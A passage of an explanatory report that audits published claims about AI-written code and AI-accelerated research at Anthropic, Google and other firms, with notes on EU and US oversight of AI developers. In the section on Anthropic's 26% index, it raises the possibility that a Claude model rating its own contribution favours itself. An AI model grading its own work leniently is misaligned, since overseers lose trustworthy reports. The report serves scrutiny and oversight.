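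In the EU, outside experts can also prompt an inquiry. The Next Web reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts began work in June 2026. If the panel finds that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can issue an alert that allows the Commission to open an investigation. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. Developers do not control what the Commission asks about in the way that OpenAI could decide which weeks METR examined.

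The United States has no comparable federal law. Subramanyam supports two proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Semafor reported in September that support was growing for a bipartisan Senate bill, while Senator Bernie Sanders planned a stricter one that would pause AI development. OpenAI says it also wants national safety regulation.

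According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Congress is unlikely to pass an AI safety law before the November elections. Meanwhile, Senator Josh Hawley has told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee plans to investigate its role in the Hugging Face attack. He sent 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response, with answers due by 1 October 2026. OpenAI had kept its response out of METR's investigation, but Congress can subpoena records that a company would prefer to withhold.

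## A worked audit of claims about AI-written software

AI companies use their own models to write software and to help develop the next models. Several have published figures on how much of this work AI does, and academics have measured output at other companies. In November 2026 METR added an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. A reader can therefore apply the eight properties to the companies' claims and compare those claims with evidence from other sources.

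Google puts AI's share of its new code at 75%, Anthropic reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. All three figures could be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the first measures a share of code, the second a count of lines and the third the speed of research.

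### What counts as AI-written code

Google has put AI's share of its new code at 25%, then 50% and then 75%. "Code" could mean characters, lines or whole changes. A line could count as AI-written when an engineer accepts it from the tool, or only if it is still there when the engineer merges the work into the shared codebase. Suppose an engineer at Larch accepts 75 lines from an AI tool, types another 25, and rewrites 30 of the AI's lines before merging. Larch could report 75% if it counts accepted lines, or 45% if it counts the AI's lines that remain at merge. Reading Google's three figures as a trend also assumes that Google counted the same way each time.

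Anthropic's claim is much more precise. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to a footnote, this is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its attribution software has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. It doesn't give the number of lines or the size of the gaps, or explain how it attributes lines that Claude wrote and a person then edited.

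The definition matters because other figures for the same company are in circulation. According to the footnote, Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. If an engineer asked Claude for a 1,000-line script to draw one chart and deleted it the same afternoon, the script would raise the leaders' figure but not the other one. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% for the whole company, and that one employee, Boris Cherny, claimed AI wrote all of his code.

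Outsiders had already disputed the higher number. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. After articles reported that this had come true at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it probably hadn't. To settle the dispute, the two sides would have to agree on whether throwaway scripts count.

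Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Fortune compares Anthropic's range with a figure of about 30% at Microsoft from nine months earlier, and with a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub. Functions can be anywhere from two to two hundred lines long. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses another unit, the pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it. In open-source repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code by the end of the study. Code pasted from a chatbot may leave no trace, so the 17% is a minimum and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 80%.

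### Eight times as many lines

*When AI builds itself* uses two different baselines for Anthropic's eightfold figure. The introduction compares today's output with 2021 to 2025, but the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so the two baselines can't both give exactly eight.

The figure is still useful as a check on the 80%. Call an engineer's daily output in 2024 one unit. Claude's share was then in the low single digits, so people wrote nearly all of it. If an engineer now merges eight units and Claude wrote 80% of them, the rest comes to

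$$8\times(1-0.8)=1.6$$

units, more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. Anthropic describes engineers who mostly direct and review, so they are unlikely to be typing 60% more than before. A likelier explanation is that automatically generated code and attribution gaps make up much of the remainder, as the footnote suggests. For the remainder merely to match the old output, Claude's share would have to be 87.5%. Either way, a share of 80% doesn't mean that people do a fifth of the work they used to do.

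Nor does eight times the code mean eight times the progress. Anthropic concedes that the figure is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what it might imply for research speed, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The discussion of his model includes a helpful limiting case. If coding used to take a share $c$ of the time on a project, and AI makes coding $a$ times faster but changes nothing else, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

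$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/a}$$

If $c$ is one half, even instant coding can only double the pace. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that AI has also sped up other parts of the job, that engineers are writing more lines for the same purpose, or that they are writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't otherwise have been done, so the four years shouldn't be counted as time saved. The benefit was fewer errors, which a count of lines of code doesn't measure.

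### An index that Claude rates

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tries to measure how much AI contributes to research as well as to code. Its best-known result is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

"Leads" is a level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL4 doesn't require Claude to choose what Anthropic studies, though someone who reads only the headline might imagine it doing so.

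凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the level. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

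The denominator of the 26% figure is uncertain because neither news report explains how much weight each category gets. If the 378 narrowest categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. But if Claude leads mostly short tasks, its share of working hours could be far below 26%.

The border between AL3 and AL4 also matters a great deal, because about 64% of the work sits just below it. Suppose that the rating model wrongly promotes one AL3 task in ten to AL4 and makes no mistakes in the other direction. If $x$ is the true percentage at AL4, and 90% of the work is at one of the two levels, then

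$$x+0.1\,(90-x)=26$$

which gives $x\approx19$. The rise since February is sturdier than the level, provided Anthropic used the same rater and instructions throughout, because even a lenient rater would have been lenient in both months.

Claude may also favour itself, as model graders tend to. Anthropic could test for this by asking staff to rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's. The outside evaluators it plans to embed are supposed to monitor this index, so they could run the same test. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, which would let readers compare figures across companies.

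### A company that tried to double its output

The best evidence on how a high share of AI-written code affects output comes from a company that doesn't develop frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer. The anonymous firm supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

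In early 2025, active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 they wrote 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed at the firm in that time, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among other developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the usage levels of April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46.

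Even that number is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. A busy month can cause heavy use as easily as result from it. Two other methods, which compare each adopter only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. The two estimates also average over all the months since adoption, so they aren't directly comparable to the 1.46.

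People may game a target, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and his colleagues looked for this and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 lines to 61. They also found that developers' extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. They couldn't tell what the additional code was worth to customers.

By the end of the study, the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, a share that looked much like Anthropic's. Output per developer had about doubled in total, but AI had raised it by perhaps a half. The increase again depended on the unit, and in one version of the model, lines per developer rose by a factor of 2.2 and pull requests by 1.8. He and colleagues also regard the firm as an unusually favourable case because it pays for AI tools without limits. The gain was much smaller in the firm's older code than in its newer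 code.

The extra code overwhelmed the people who check it. The number of pull requests in the whole company grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%. In absolute terms, the number that no person reviewed grew by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{3.1\times32}{11}\approx9$$

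Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. Colleagues didn't reverse changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, He et al. had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

Anthropic has the same bottleneck and has also turned to automated review. It reports that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, in the open-source repositories, the rate of human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for who the contributors were, which suggests that it reflects who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI code.

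### From code to releases and discoveries

A merged pull request is only a step towards software that people can use. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, activity per release would have more than doubled ($2.8/1.3\approx2.2$). This is consistent with both Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines and the more modest gains elsewhere, because the studies measure different stages between writing code and people using the software, and the gains are smaller at later stages. Downloads are also an imperfect measure, because people have only so much use for new software, however good it is.

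Research also requires someone to judge whether a result is any good. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

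Two cases can't establish a success rate. Agents that succeeded on three quarters of such questions would still fail both of two independent tries about 6% of the time. The authors who judged the work also knew their own answers, so they were well informed but may have been strict.

In its own experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result probably differs so much from that of Kirgis and colleagues because Anthropic's staff had chosen a problem with a numerical score to raise, whereas the agents in the other study had to produce something that an expert would accept. Anthropic adds that the result didn't carry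 over cleanly to full-sized models.

Another of Anthropic's results shows how much the selection rule can matter. The company tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher in the middle of a project, with another Claude model as judge. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both figures, the second in a footnote. A random sample of moments would show how Claude compares with a researcher on an ordinary day, which is what most readers want to know.

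### How fast Anthropic's models improve

The companies' figures on code matter mainly because AI that speeds up AI research could make every later risk arrive sooner. Anthropic has tried to estimate that speedup directly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion. It objected that the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do the whole job.

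The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and interviewed around 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

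The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may have doubled or increased by only half. METR got a higher figure than the Haiku card because it included models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Opus 5.5 card and METR therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline figures.

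METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that Claude made them about four times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. The answers could still be consistent with a doubling, because by the formula for coding speed, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work and none on the rest would double the overall pace.

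METR names several weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be where AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A larger problem for readers is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

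METR read both the public and the private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had incentives in both directions. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors like fast progress, but a company that promises to take precautions once its research speeds up enough also has a reason to find that it hasn't. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

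### The claims, graded

In the table, "strong" means that outsiders analysed the records and published their method and uncertainty. "Fair" means that the claim is clear but readers can't check the key evidence. "Weak" means that it isn't clear enough what the number measures.

| Claim as published | Grade | Strongest version the evidence supports | Disclosure that would improve it most |
|---|---|---|---|
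| Google: AI writes 75% of new code, up from 25% and 50% | Weak | By Google's own count, AI produces a large and growing part of its new code | The unit, and whether Google counts code when engineers accept it or when they merge it |
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Fair | Anthropic attributes over 80% of the lines it merged to production to Claude | Error rates for the attribution software, from a random sample of lines |
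| Anthropic: engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 | Fair | Engineers merge several times as many lines, and productivity has risen by less | The share of the new lines still in use six months later |
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | Weak for the level, fair for the rise | Claude's own ratings show a steep rise since February in tasks it can mostly do under supervision | The weight of each category, and blind human ratings of the same tasks |
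| Opus 5.5 system card: no sustained doubling of development speed | Fair | In September, Anthropic saw a speed-up but didn't judge it a lasting doubling | The result with unreleased models included |
| METR: Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | Fair | On tasks that are easy to check, progress is probably 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast, and AI is probably the main cause | The index score and date of each unreleased model |
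| He and colleagues: pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, with AI's effect at about 1.46 | Strong | At one firm well suited to AI, its use probably raised the number of pull requests, by an uncertain amount | What the extra pull requests did for customers |
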